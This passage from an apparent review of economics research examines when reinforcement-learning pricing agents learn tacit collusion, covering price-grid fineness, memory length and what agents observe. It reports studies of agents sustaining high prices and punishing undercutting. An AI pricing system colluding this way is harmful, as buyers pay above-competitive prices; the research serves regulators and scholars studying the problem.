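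Cartea and colleagues then simulated which of these equilibria learners reach when they have no memory and see only their own profits. One group of learners gradually shifted probability towards actions that had earned more than average. With μ = 2 and a tick of 1, this group ended at the lower markup from about 76 percent of starting points and at the higher one from the rest. Across a range of values of μ, shrinking the tick from 1 to 0.1 reduced the group's excess profit from 20–30 percent to zero, measured on the same scale as the profit gain.

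A smaller tick helped buyers much less when the market makers were Q-learners. It removes equilibria with high prices, but the Q-learners' excess profit fell only from 30–40 percent to 20–30 percent because they often got stuck at markups that were not equilibria. In one case, a market maker stayed at a markup of 2 and earned 0.24 per round while its rival charged 1 and earned 0.88. The first market maker would have earned 0.50 by switching to 1.

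Cartea and colleagues call it tacit collusion when learners settle on a more profitable equilibrium than the most competitive one. Harrington's definition would exclude most of these cases, because learners don't need to threaten retaliation when undercutting is unprofitable even for one round. Cartea and colleagues do argue, though, that the learners gradually adapt to a rival's price cuts in a way that resembles punishment.

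The smaller tick also slows learning. With a tick of 1, learners that post an offer every millisecond settle after about 33 minutes. With a tick of 0.1, they have many more actions to compare and take about 8.5 trading days. If their markups start high, buyers pay high prices for longer. Cartea and colleagues therefore favour a tick that is small enough to allow undercutting but not as small as possible.

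### Two sweeps of the same market

Calvano and colleagues raised the number of prices in their test market from 15 to 50 and then to 100. They suspected that more prices might lead to misunderstandings between sellers that cannot communicate. The profit gain fell, but it was still 70 percent with 100 prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper decline. They kept the span of the grid fixed and trained 1,024 pairs on each of four grids, for two million periods each:

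| Prices | Table entries | Training periods per entry | Price index | Equivalent profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The last column uses the demand formula to convert the price index to a common scale, assuming that both sellers charge the same constant price. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. With 100 prices, the two experiments report 0.70 and 0.24, but on the common scale the figures are 0.70 and 0.37, which is still a large gap.

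The experiments also stopped training at different points. Calvano and colleagues trained until the sellers' strategies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for two million periods on every grid, so with 100 prices each table entry could be updated only twice on average.

Running until the strategies are stable does not solve the problem, however, because exploration runs out. The baseline exploration probability e^(−βt) sums to 1/β over all periods, which gives each seller an average of 250,000 exploratory moves, however long training lasts. That is an average of 74 per entry in a table with 3,375 entries, but only 0.25 in a table with 1,000,000, so at least three-quarters of the larger table's entries never receive an exploratory move. (Calvano and colleagues give a lower baseline figure of about 20 per entry because they count only visits where the sellers had also chosen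 the previous period's prices at random. By that count, the average with 100 prices is about 0.08.) Once exploration has faded, further training updates only the entries along the path the sellers already follow.

Calvano and colleagues note that they held β constant and that the larger table would need more experimentation to reach the same level of learning. Because of this confound, neither sweep isolates the effect of a finer grid.

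### What the agents on fine grids had learned

The agents on the finest grids seem to have learned very little. Their price index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random. The original experiment takes its starting values from play against such a rival, so its tables give 1.58 as the best price in every state before any learning. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started their tables in the same way, their agents ended at almost exactly the price they started with.

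The spread of the results supports the same conclusion. With fifteen prices, the standard deviation of the price index across pairs was 0.13. With 100 or 200 prices, it was below 0.003, so practically every pair ended at the same price. Trial-and-error learning normally produces different outcomes in different runs, because each pair has a different history.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the sweep as support for their visitation funnel, which predicts weaker coordination with a larger table. The data fit this account. But if the agents in the sweep had barely trained, the data don't show that well-trained agents would coordinate less on a fine grid.

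It is still unclear why the agents in the earlier sweep reached 70 percent with so little exploration. Their starting values may act as a mild version of the optimistic initialization that Asker and colleagues used. Charging 1.58 against a random rival earns about 0.31 per period, a profit gain of 80 percent and much more than two competing sellers earn. The sellers may therefore keep switching prices until both earn nearly 0.31. This is a conjecture, but it fits another result from Calvano and colleagues, who found that agents with high starting values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly.

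In the three-seller market, more exploration raised the profit gain from 64 to nearly 75 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much a lack of exploration matters. The table there has 15 times as many entries as the baseline table, while the table for two sellers with 100 prices has almost 300 times as many. If too little exploration lowered the three sellers' profit gain by about 11 points, it could easily account for the whole drop from 85 to 70 percent with 100 prices.

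The check is imperfect because the team also changed the learning rate, and a third seller changes the incentives. A direct test would scale up exploration along with the grid but would be slow. To give each of a million entries 74 exploratory moves, each seller would have to explore 74 million times. The probability of exploring would then take about 290 million periods to fall below 2 percent, compared with about one million in the baseline.

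### Sellers that take turns

Small tables largely avoid this problem. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers of identical products that take turns setting a price. Each price lasts two periods, and the seller setting a price sees only its rival's current price. Costs are zero, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheaper seller makes all the sales, 1 − p units at a price of p. The monopoly price is 0.5, and two sellers that share the market at this price each earn 0.125 per period.

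A seller's table has 49 entries with seven prices and 625 with 25 prices. The exploration schedule gives each seller about 18,000 exploratory moves in a run of 500,000 periods, or about 29 per entry even on the finer grid, so poor exploration is a less likely explanation here than in the two sweeps.

On the grid of seven prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with a constant price above the competitive benchmark and with neither seller able to gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these, the sellers charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller in those 241 runs to cut its price, a price war followed, and that seller lost more than it had gained from the cut. Prices jumped back to the monopoly level within a few periods.

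On the grid of 25 prices, most runs fell into Edgeworth cycles and hardly any ended in equilibrium. In an Edgeworth cycle, the sellers undercut each other by small steps until one of them raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. In each run the same seller always made the jump, which was costly because its rival could then undercut it and serve the whole market. The rival usually earned about as much as it would have by sharing the monopoly profit, and sometimes more. The two sellers' average profit stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark, which was also based on a price cycle and not on prices equal to cost.

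A likely reason for the change is that a small undercut is more profitable on the fine grid. On the coarse grid, a seller making the smallest possible cut from the monopoly price charges 0.333 and earns 0.222 in that period. On the fine grid, it can charge 0.458 and earn 0.248, nearly the whole monopoly profit of 0.25. A coarse grid also raises the price that sellers can sustain without coordination. If both charge one step above cost, which is a one-shot equilibrium on either grid, each earns 0.069 with seven prices and 0.020 with 25.

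Klein's results are therefore better evidence than the two sweeps that a finer grid itself makes steady coordination harder. With the fine grid, prices kept moving instead of settling at a constant high level, but they were still high on average, so buyers did not get competitive prices.

### The range of prices

The range of a price grid can matter as much as its fineness, and choosing the range requires knowledge that the agents are supposed to lack. In the standard test market, the designer sets the range around the Nash and monopoly prices, which requires knowing the sellers' costs and the demand for their products. A firm entering an unfamiliar market would have to guess the range.

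The range also excludes very low prices. Its lowest price, 1.43, is 43 percent above cost, so both sellers keep a substantial margin even in the worst price war. When the agents choose at random at the start of training, their prices average 1.70, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels. Each agent therefore begins by learning to respond to a rival whose prices are mostly high.

Calvano and colleagues found that widening the price range in both directions made little difference, which they attribute to the agents never settling on very low or very high prices. But extending the range only downwards, to just below cost, reduced the profit gain, though it remained above 60 percent. The agents did not end up at the new low prices, so those prices must have affected the outcome by changing what happened during training. Calvano and colleagues likewise conclude that the way coordination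 arises depends on history. When the range is extended downwards, random prices average about 1.48, close to the Nash price, so early experience is much less favourable to high prices.

This test is also confounded, because a designer who extends the range must either space the same number of prices more widely or add prices and enlarge the table. The result still suggests that the choice of lowest allowed price can affect how much buyers pay, even if nobody ever settles on the prices at the bottom of the list.

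### Prices without a grid

Some learning methods need neither price steps nor a table. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) let two sellers in the standard test market choose any price within the usual range. Each used soft actor-critic, a method that trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the long-run value of any price, given what both sellers charged last period. The actor takes the same two prices and produces the average and spread of the distribution from which the agent draws its next price.

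Training adjusts the critic to fit the profits recorded so far. It adjusts the actor to favour prices that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. Methods that improve the rule for choosing actions through many small adjustments like this are called policy-gradient methods. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. This cannot happen in Q-learning, which treats prices such as 1.54 and 1.58 as unrelated options.

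In Frick's 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, the profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. The average is modest, since two sellers choosing prices at random from the same range would earn more. Frick puts their profit gain at 40 percent, and averaging over the demand formula gives about 50.

Frick also repeated the forced price cut, which was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. In most of the others, it raised profit only slightly, typically by a few hundredths of a percent. But the share of unprofitable cuts is a poor measure of punishment by itself. It was higher, at 41 percent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level and a seller had little to gain from cutting its price even without punishment.

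The rivals' responses are more informative. In the runs where undercutting was unprofitable, the rival charged a low price for one period, and then both sellers gradually raised their prices again. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when made once, 83 percent were still unprofitable when repeated for five periods. Repeating the cut is a stronger test than making it once, though it doesn't cover every plan a seller could follow. At least some pairs seem to have learned to retaliate without a price grid, and the steps between prices cannot explain their profits.

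The average profit gain of 30 percent is much lower than the 85 percent that Q-learning reached on fifteen prices. This does not show that continuous prices weaken coordination, because Frick also changed the learning method, trained for a much shorter time, and had the agents maximize average profit instead of discounted profit. The range of prices stayed the same, so the designer still had to know the Nash and monopoly prices.

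Adding a third seller lowered the profit gain of Frick's neural-network agents from about 30 to 25 percent, although Frick did not adjust exploration. With Q-learning and a fixed exploration schedule, the gain had fallen from 85 to 64 percent. A neural network does not need a separate entry for every combination of prices, so the smaller drop is consistent with the growth of the table having caused much of the decline under Q-learning. However, a gain that starts at 30 percent also has less room to fall.

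The learning method can matter more than whether prices are continuous. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method. Agents using it reached a profit gain of more than 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. If prices changed every hour, 5,000 periods would take seven months, while 50,000 would take almost six years. But these agents charged high prices whatever their rival did. They had not learned to punish undercutting, so a rival could have exploited them by cutting its price.

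## How far back must an agent remember to coordinate?

Frick's second group of agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so they made no use of what they remembered. Agents do need memory to punish undercutting, but game theorists have shown that one period is often enough for rational players. Some learning agents, however, reach high prices with no memory, and others cooperate less when they can remember more.

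### How much memory an equilibrium needs

Sellers without memory cannot punish, so they have no equilibrium at the monopoly price. At the other extreme, the *folk theorem* describes players who remember everything. If they care enough about the future, an equilibrium can give them almost any feasible combination of payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The theorem does not predict which of these outcomes they will reach.

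This result does not require unlimited memory. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) proves that sufficiently patient players can approximately sustain the same payoffs with strategies that depend on only a finite number of past periods. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that a single period is enough when players have a rich set of actions. However, *One - Memory in Repeated Games* (Barlo and Carmona, 2007) constructs games with equilibrium payoffs that no one-period strategies can support in equilibrium.

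Harrington's bookseller example shows why the number of actions matters. Undercutting the high price earns a seller 6 instead of 4, a gain of 2. One period of low prices costs it 2 in the next period, which is worth only 2δ today and never outweighs the gain. Permanent low prices deter undercutting once δ reaches 0.5. Two periods are enough once 2δ + 2δ² reaches 2, at a δ of about 0.62.

With only two prices, sellers that remember one period cannot carry out the two-period punishment. Last period's prices look the same after the first period of punishment as after the second, so the sellers cannot tell when to stop. A third price, slightly different from the low one, would solve the problem. The sellers could charge it in the second period of punishment and, on seeing it, know that the punishment was over. A finer price grid can therefore partly substitute for a longer memory.

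A longer memory adds strategies without removing the old ones. With two players, two actions and a memory of k periods, the number of strategies that never randomize is 2^(2^(2k)), which is 16 for k = 1, 65,536 for k = 2 and about 18 billion billion for k = 3. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) studied players who take turns learning the best strategy against each other, and proved that any equilibrium they can reach with a short memory remains an equilibrium when both have a longer one. This applies to both permanent defection and cooperation, so theory gives no general reason to expect that a second or third period of memory will make learners more or less likely to cooperate.

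### What one period can express

Eschenbaum and Meylahn reduced the standard test market to three prices: the Nash price, the monopoly price and the price halfway between them. Without memory, the demand formula leaves only one equilibrium, in which both sellers charge the Nash price. With one period of memory, each seller has nine states and 3⁹ = 19,683 possible strategies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn list 101 pairs of strategies that form an equilibrium at some discount factor.

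They classify each equilibrium by the prices its largest group of connected states leads to. Sellers end at the Nash price in 28 equilibria, at the halfway price in 48 and at the monopoly price in 25. But 27 of the 28 equilibria in the Nash-price group also contain a grim trigger that sustains a higher price if the sellers start at that price, so only one of the 101 equilibria is competitive from every starting point.

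The halfway price is particularly easy to enforce. By the demand formula, a seller that cuts from the halfway price to the Nash price gains only 0.006 in that period, but loses 0.081 in one period of punishment. The threat of punishment deters this cut for any δ above about 0.07, so even very impatient sellers could sustain the halfway price. But we can't tell from a count of equilibria how often learners reach each one, and learners can also end up in none of the 101.

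### High prices with no memory

Waltman and Kaymak reported an early counterexample to the prediction that memoryless agents cannot sustain collusion in *Q-learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (2008). Their Q-learners set quantities rather than prices, and sustained collusion without remembering anything. Asker and colleagues later found high prices among memoryless sellers, but Calvano and colleagues found that such sellers compete if they explore enough at random.

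Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They study markets in which the cheaper seller serves everyone and equal prices split the buyers. Without exploration, two memoryless Q-learners eventually settle on a common price, which can be any price on the grid. Xu and Zhao prove that if both sellers instead keep exploring forever with a small constant probability ε, the long-run share of time they spend away from the Nash price goes to zero as ε does.

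The proof compares how hard it is to leave each resting point. A single exploratory move can shift the sellers away from any common price above Nash, and some series of such moves brings them down to the Nash price. Once their estimates have settled there, it takes two exploratory moves in the same period to shift them away. If ε is one in a thousand, that happens about once in a million periods.

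Collusion without memory must therefore fail eventually, but it can last extremely long, because exploration also makes low prices look better than they are. Suppose buyers pay up to 1, costs are zero, and two sellers share the market at a price of 0.8. Each earns 0.40 per period, so with δ at 0.9 the entry for that price is 0.40/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0. One seller tries a price of 0.2. It wins every buyer but earns only 0.20, and the learning rule adds 0.9 × 4.0 for the future, so the entry for 0.2 moves towards 3.8. Charging 0.2 in every period would be worth only 2.0. The entry is inflated because the rule values the future as if the seller will go straight back to sharing the market at 0.8.

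Suppose several such trials have brought the entry for 0.2 close to 3.8, and the rival then undercuts to 0.7. The seller at 0.8 sells nothing, its entry for 0.8 falls, and it switches to 0.2. It now earns 0.20 per period, and the entry for 0.2 falls towards 2.0 until another price has a higher entry. The rival sells nothing at 0.7 and also changes its price. Both may return to high prices, and the undercutting starts again.

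The prices cycle, but whenever a seller settles on a low price and later abandons it, its estimate for that price has fallen. If nothing raised these estimates again, the sellers would run out of inflated ones and end at the Nash price. But further exploration of unprofitable prices raises them. In the example, the inflation can reach δ/(1 − δ) times the difference between the two per-period profits. This maximum is 0.2 when δ is 0.5, 1.8 when it is 0.9 and 3.8 when it is 0.95.

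Xu and Zhao approximate this process by a random walk, a series of random steps along a line with the Nash price at one end. Each exploratory move takes the sellers one step closer to the Nash price with probability p, one step further away with probability q, or nowhere. If the line has L steps and p and q differ, the expected number of exploratory moves from the far end is

L/(p − q) + [ q/(p − q)² ] × [ (q/p)^L − 1 ].

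With 20 steps, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the walk takes about 180 moves. Swapping p and q raises this to about 100,000. A higher δ lengthens the line and makes backward steps more likely, so in simulations with 100 prices, the time to reach the Nash price grew faster than exponentially as δ rose. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices, the walk drifted towards competition and finished in a manageable time.

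The theorem assumes that exploration never stops, but in most pricing experiments it fades away, and the sellers keep whatever common price they have when it ends. The theorem also assumes that sellers try all prices with roughly similar probability. As Xu and Zhao note, Dolgopolov (2024) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive when agents mostly explore actions they already rate highly. Removing an agent's memory therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices within any period that matters to buyers.

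### Giving pricing agents more memory

Memoryless agents did compete in a simulated wireless market. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, Zai and Berry (2026) modeled one provider with its own band of radio spectrum and two that share a band. Customers care about congestion as well as price. Each provider chose among ten prices using a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. Agents that saw no past prices converged to the lowest available price, while agents that saw longer histories learned higher prices.

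Zai and Berry conclude that memory is critical to coordination. Theory predicts the direction of the effect, but the results are averages over only six runs, and they did not test whether the agents responded to a price cut. The higher prices could therefore come from punishment or from a harder learning problem. The customers' loss is also less clear than in the standard test market. In a version with only the two sharing providers and two rounds of history, total welfare was somewhat higher at the learned prices than under competition, because higher prices reduced crowding on the shared band.

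When agents use tables, a longer memory spreads their exploration over more entries, as a finer price grid does. In the standard test market, increasing memory from k = 1 to k = 2 enlarges the table from 3,375 to 759,375 entries. On the baseline schedule, the average number of exploratory moves per entry falls from 74 to 0.33, so at least two-thirds of the entries receive none.

Klein's market, in which two sellers take turns choosing among seven prices, keeps the tables small enough to avoid most of this problem. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, used it to test sellers with unequal memories. A seller with one period of memory has 49 table entries and a seller with two has 343, so even the larger table gets about 50 exploratory moves per entry. Siegieda ran each combination 1,000 times and sorted the runs by where prices ended:

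| Outcome | One period each | One period against none | One period against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Fixed price of 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average of the lower price | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The last row, calculated from Siegieda's averages for each group of runs, approximates what buyers pay, since they buy from the cheaper seller.

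Prices settled more often when the sellers' memories differed, and Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilizes collusion. But when one seller had no memory, prices mostly settled at 1/6, one step above cost. That price is a one-shot equilibrium, which sellers can sustain without threats. In that case, buyers paid much less than when both sellers had one period of memory.

In the other 26 percent of those runs, prices stayed high although nothing enforced them. Once trained, the memoryless seller charges the same price whatever happens. If that price is 1/2, the other seller could charge 1/3 in every period and earn 0.222 instead of 0.125. It had evidently not learned this more profitable response.

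Pairing a seller that remembers one period with a seller that remembers two supports Siegieda's conclusion better. The monopoly price became twice as common, cycles became rare, and buyers paid more. In the few runs that still cycled, the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 per period and its rival earned 0.059. But Siegieda did not pair two sellers that both remembered two periods, so the higher prices could come from the extra memory rather than from the difference between the sellers' memories. The information that the second period adds is also specific to this market. It shows the seller its own previous price, which could help it tell whether its rival is undercutting it or responding to its own low price.

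### The prisoner's dilemma as a cleaner test

The booksellers' game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which charging the high price is cooperating and charging the low price is defecting. Because each seller has only two actions, a Q-learner's table has 8 entries for k = 1, 32 for k = 2 and 128 for k = 3. Researchers can train tables this small thoroughly and, for k = 1, read the strategy directly from the table. Sandholm and Crites were already studying Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma in 1996.

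Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners with one period of memory can learn to cooperate using a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*. Under this strategy, which is the same as the booksellers' one-period punishment, a player cooperates if both players made the same choice last round and defects otherwise. It can be an equilibrium only if δ exceeds the gain from one defection divided by the loss from one round of punishment.

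In the simplest version of the proof there is no exploration, and both players start by defecting in every state:

1. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Eventually it falls below the starting estimate for cooperating there, and the players begin to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation.
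3. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the players cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They have now learned win-stay, lose-shift, and they keep cooperating.

The starting estimates must be moderately optimistic. In the two-price version of the test market with δ at 0.95, charging the low price forever is worth 4.46 and charging the high price forever is worth 6.75. The proof requires the estimate for charging high after both charged low to start between 4.46 and about 5.58, and the estimate for charging high after both charged high to start between 5.58 and 6.75. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore a little, provided the learning rate is small enough.

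The main limitation is that the two players share one table of estimates, so they always hold the same strategy and neither has to wait for the other to begin cooperating. Two firms that train their agents separately don't have this advantage.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained players with separate tables and varied their memory from one to three rounds. Mutual defection gives each player 25, and mutual cooperation gives each R, which is 32, 40 or 48. If only one player defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. Kasberger and colleagues made exploration decline more slowly for larger tables, so that every entry got the same expected number of random visits. This removes much of the confound present in the pricing experiments.

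With δ at 0.95, fully trained players cooperated in the following percentages of rounds. Low exploration means about 20 random visits per entry, as in the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, and high exploration means 1,000:

| Exploration | Reward R | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 38 | 33 | 30 |
| Low | 40 | 55 | 45 | 41 |
| Low | 48 | 60 | 49 | 46 |
| High | 32 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
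| High | 40 | 85 | 97 | 91 |
| High | 48 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

At low exploration, each extra round of memory reduced cooperation, even though the number of random visits per entry stayed the same. At high exploration, a second round increased cooperation when the reward was 40 or 48. But when players cared less about the future, extra memory reduced cooperation even at high exploration. With δ at 0.75 and a reward of 48, cooperation fell from 27 percent with one round of memory to 3 percent with two and zero with three. Averaged over all settings, a second round added only about one percentage point. Kasberger and colleagues call memory a second-order factor compared with δ and the reward, but the average is small partly because it combines large effects in opposite directions.

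The players' strategies help explain why exploration matters so much. With one round of memory, low exploration and a reward of 48, about 64 percent of players cooperated only after mutual defection. This is the intermediate strategy in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two players that use it cooperate in only half of all rounds. When δ and the reward were high, more exploration made this strategy less common and win-stay, lose-shift more common. Many pairs that explored little seem to have stopped partway along the path the proof describes.

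A third round of memory might help when it takes three rounds of punishment to deter defection, as in the row for high exploration and a reward of 32. There, a player that defects gains 50 − 32 = 18, then loses 32 − 25 = 7 in each round of punishment. With δ at 0.95, the discounted losses total 6.7 over one round, 13.0 over two and 19.0 over three, so only the three-round punishment outweighs the gain. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at this reward, but its single round of punishment is too weak. Cooperation rose from 8 to 19 percent when players could remember three rounds, as this calculation would suggest. The match may be a coincidence, because other strategies could also produce such a rise.

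In theory, one round of memory would have been enough to sustain cooperation at that reward, since grim trigger works for any δ above 0.72. But players that trained with a fixed partner hardly ever learned grim trigger, however many rounds they remembered. It became the main cooperative strategy only when Kasberger and colleagues repeatedly rematched players with one round of memory within groups of ten. In that setting, cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40.

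Kasberger and colleagues also compared the Q-learners with people playing the same game in laboratories. At low exploration, people cooperated more than Q-learners with one round of memory in all twelve combinations of δ and reward, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. When δ and the reward were high, people relied mainly on grim trigger and tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move), including versions that look back two or three rounds. Q-learners with three rounds of memory could have represented these strategies, but at low exploration they cooperated less than people in every combination.

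## Does it matter what the agents can observe?

A seller with one period of memory can remember both sellers' prices, only its own price, the market price or a label attached to the customer. Experiments that change what the seller remembers usually also change the size of the table, so their results are as hard to interpret as those on memory length. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, avoids this problem with a mathematical analysis in which the state always takes one of two values and only its meaning changes.

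### Two states of the same size

Possnig's two sellers play a Cournot game, in which each chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Random noise also moves the price. Holding back output corresponds to charging a high price in the earlier examples. Both sellers earn more if both hold back, but either could gain for a period by producing more.

Each seller has a plan, which assigns one output to each state. It also estimates the long-run value of every output. In each period, it moves its plan a small step towards the outputs with the highest estimates, plus some random noise, and the steps shrink over time. Once the steps are small, the plan closely follows the solution of a differential equation:

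rate of change of the plan = best response to the rival's plan − current plan.

The sellers' plans stop changing at an equilibrium, where each plan is a best response to the other, but the noise keeps pushing them away from it. If the equation moves the plans back, the equilibrium is stable, and Possnig proves that the sellers settle there with positive probability. If it moves them further away, the sellers never settle there. The plans may also cycle forever, so learning does not have to end in an equilibrium.

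The competitive equilibrium is the one in which both sellers produce the one-shot Nash output in both states, A and B. Sellers cannot learn it if

| r + δ × v × (a + b) / w | > 1,

and they can learn it if the left side is below 1. Here r is the amount by which a seller would change its output in a one-shot game if its rival produced one more unit. It lies between −1 and 0. The terms a and b are the effects of one more unit of output on the probability of moving from A to B and from B to A. The factor v measures how strongly the rival's output affects a seller's profit, relative to how sharply that profit bends as the seller changes its own output. Finally, w is 1 + δ × (probability of moving from A to B − probability of staying in B).

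The term r describes ordinary competition, and the other term describes the sellers' concern about which state comes next. If output has no overall effect on switching between states, only r remains, and the sellers can learn to compete.

Possnig compares two ways of defining the state:

- The state records whether the last price was low (A) or high (B). Producing more makes a low price more likely, which raises the chance of moving from B to A and lowers the chance of moving from A to B by the same amount. The terms a and b cancel, so the sellers can learn the competitive equilibrium.
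- A low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. Producing more now makes a switch more likely from either state, so a and b add up. If they are large enough, the sellers can never learn the competitive equilibrium.

For example, suppose the price is 300 minus total output, plus noise, and production costs nothing. Each seller produces 100 under competition, r is −0.5 and v is 50. If low prices occur half the time under competition and δ is 0.95, the switching state rules out competition once an extra unit of output raises the chance of a low price by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens when the standard deviation of the price is below about 25, a quarter of the competitive price.

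The switching state also lets the sellers punish overproduction. They can cooperate in state A by producing little. A low price then suggests that someone produced too much and moves them to state B, where both produce a lot. High output makes another low price likely, which returns them to A. Possnig proves that in a broad class of markets with patient sellers, some switching state makes competition unlearnable and supports such a collusive equilibrium. In the same markets, competition is the only symmetric equilibrium when the state records the last price. Whether learners reach the collusive equilibrium depends on a separate stability condition.

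Each state fits into a single bit, so table size cannot explain the difference. Memory may explain part of it, because each switch starts from the previous state, and the current state therefore still depends on prices from the distant past, in compressed form. The proofs also assume that the sellers' value estimates become accurate, which does not happen when a Q-learner explores too little.

### Agents that see only their own price

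Simulations show a different effect of restricting the state. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained Q-learners in the standard test market with twenty prices and eight cost levels. Agents that saw both sellers' last prices reached average profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87. They then switched learning off and gave each agent a partner that had trained separately under the same conditions. Profits fell to about the one-shot Nash level and did not recover. When the new partner had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average.

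Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned responses that worked only with its training partner. They then let each agent see only its own last price, which cut the table from 8,000 entries to 400. In training, these agents earned high profits only in some settings, mainly at the higher cost levels. Whether high or low, their profits stayed almost exactly the same with a new partner.

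With learning off, an agent that sees only its own last price chooses its next price from that alone, so its partner can't affect what it charges. For example, if it charges 2.10 after 1.90, and 2.20 after either 2.10 or 2.20, it will climb from 1.90 to 2.20 and stay there with any partner. An agent that sees both prices has 400 situations to respond to, and a new partner can lead it into many that it hasn't encountered since early training.

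For the same reason, the restricted agent cannot punish anyone. A rival could undercut it in every period and meet no response until learning resumed. Eschenbaum and colleagues call the result robust collusion, but it doesn't meet Harrington's definition because no threat of punishment keeps prices high. The price grid doesn't explain the profits either, since at the higher cost levels two sellers pricing at random would earn less than under competition. The most likely explanation is that the agents never discovered which price cuts would be profitable.

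This complicates the idea of protecting buyers by hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents. Hiding them prevents retaliation, but prices can still be high and stay high when an agent is paired with a new rival. High prices that depend on agents observing each other usually don't persist after such a change.

### Sellers that see only the market price

In many markets, a seller sees an overall result and has to guess what its rivals did. Green and Porter showed in 1984 that rational firms can collude even then. The firms start a temporary price war whenever the market price falls below a threshold, although they cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand was weak.

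Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested whether Q-learners could do the same. Two sellers choose among fifteen outputs from 70 to 105. The price equals a demand level minus total output, and the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each seller produces 100 under competition and 75 under full collusion. A seller that produced 85 and sees a price of 120 cannot tell whether its rival produced 85 when demand was weak (290) or 105 when demand was strong (310).

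The researchers compared sellers that saw both outputs with sellers that saw only the last market price, with and without random demand. The average profit gains, in percent, were:

| What sellers see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| Market price only | 89.6 | 76.3 |

When demand was constant, sellers that saw less colluded more. They could work out total output exactly from the price, and their table had 555 entries instead of 3,375, so each entry got about 450 exploratory moves on average instead of 74. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that better learning or simpler strategies could explain the increase in collusion.

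Random demand lowered the profit gain by 13.4 points for sellers that saw only the price and by 4.4 points for those that saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to not observing the rival clearly. Taking this difference removes the effect of table size if that effect is the same with and without random demand. Buyers still pay more because of the remaining collusion. If both sellers produce the same amount, a profit gain of 76 percent means about 87 units each and a price of about 126, compared with 100 under competition.

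With five demand levels from 250 to 350, sellers that saw only the price had a profit gain of 72 percent, compared with 84 percent for those that saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues estimate the effect of poor observation at about 17 points. But the direct gap of 12 points may be a better guide, because their figures for constant demand are identical to those in the smaller experiment, even though the sellers now had 27 outputs to choose from.

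One period of memory is too short for Green and Porter's price wars, because the low price during a war would keep restarting it. On average, the Q-learners avoided this by producing more the lower the last price was, but never enough to push the price down as far again. Each round of punishment was therefore milder than the one before, and output gradually returned to its earlier level. But strategies varied a lot across sessions, and an average of many different strategies can look more orderly than any of them. The forced deviations in this experiment also share the weakness of the earlier price-cut tests.

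These agents coordinated with new partners better than agents in the original pricing experiment. When Calzolari and colleagues rematched them with learning on and exploration off, the profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 percent, then recovered to more than 60 percent within a few thousand periods. In the original experiment, where agents saw both prices, the gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. The markets differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that a smaller state leaves fewer responses that can differ between partners.

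The collusion is consistent with Possnig's result that sellers who see the last price can learn to compete. Possnig proves only that they reach the competitive equilibrium with some positive probability. The proof that no other symmetric equilibrium exists applies when the state sorts prices into just high and low, whereas the colluding sellers distinguished 37 prices.

### Seeing prices late

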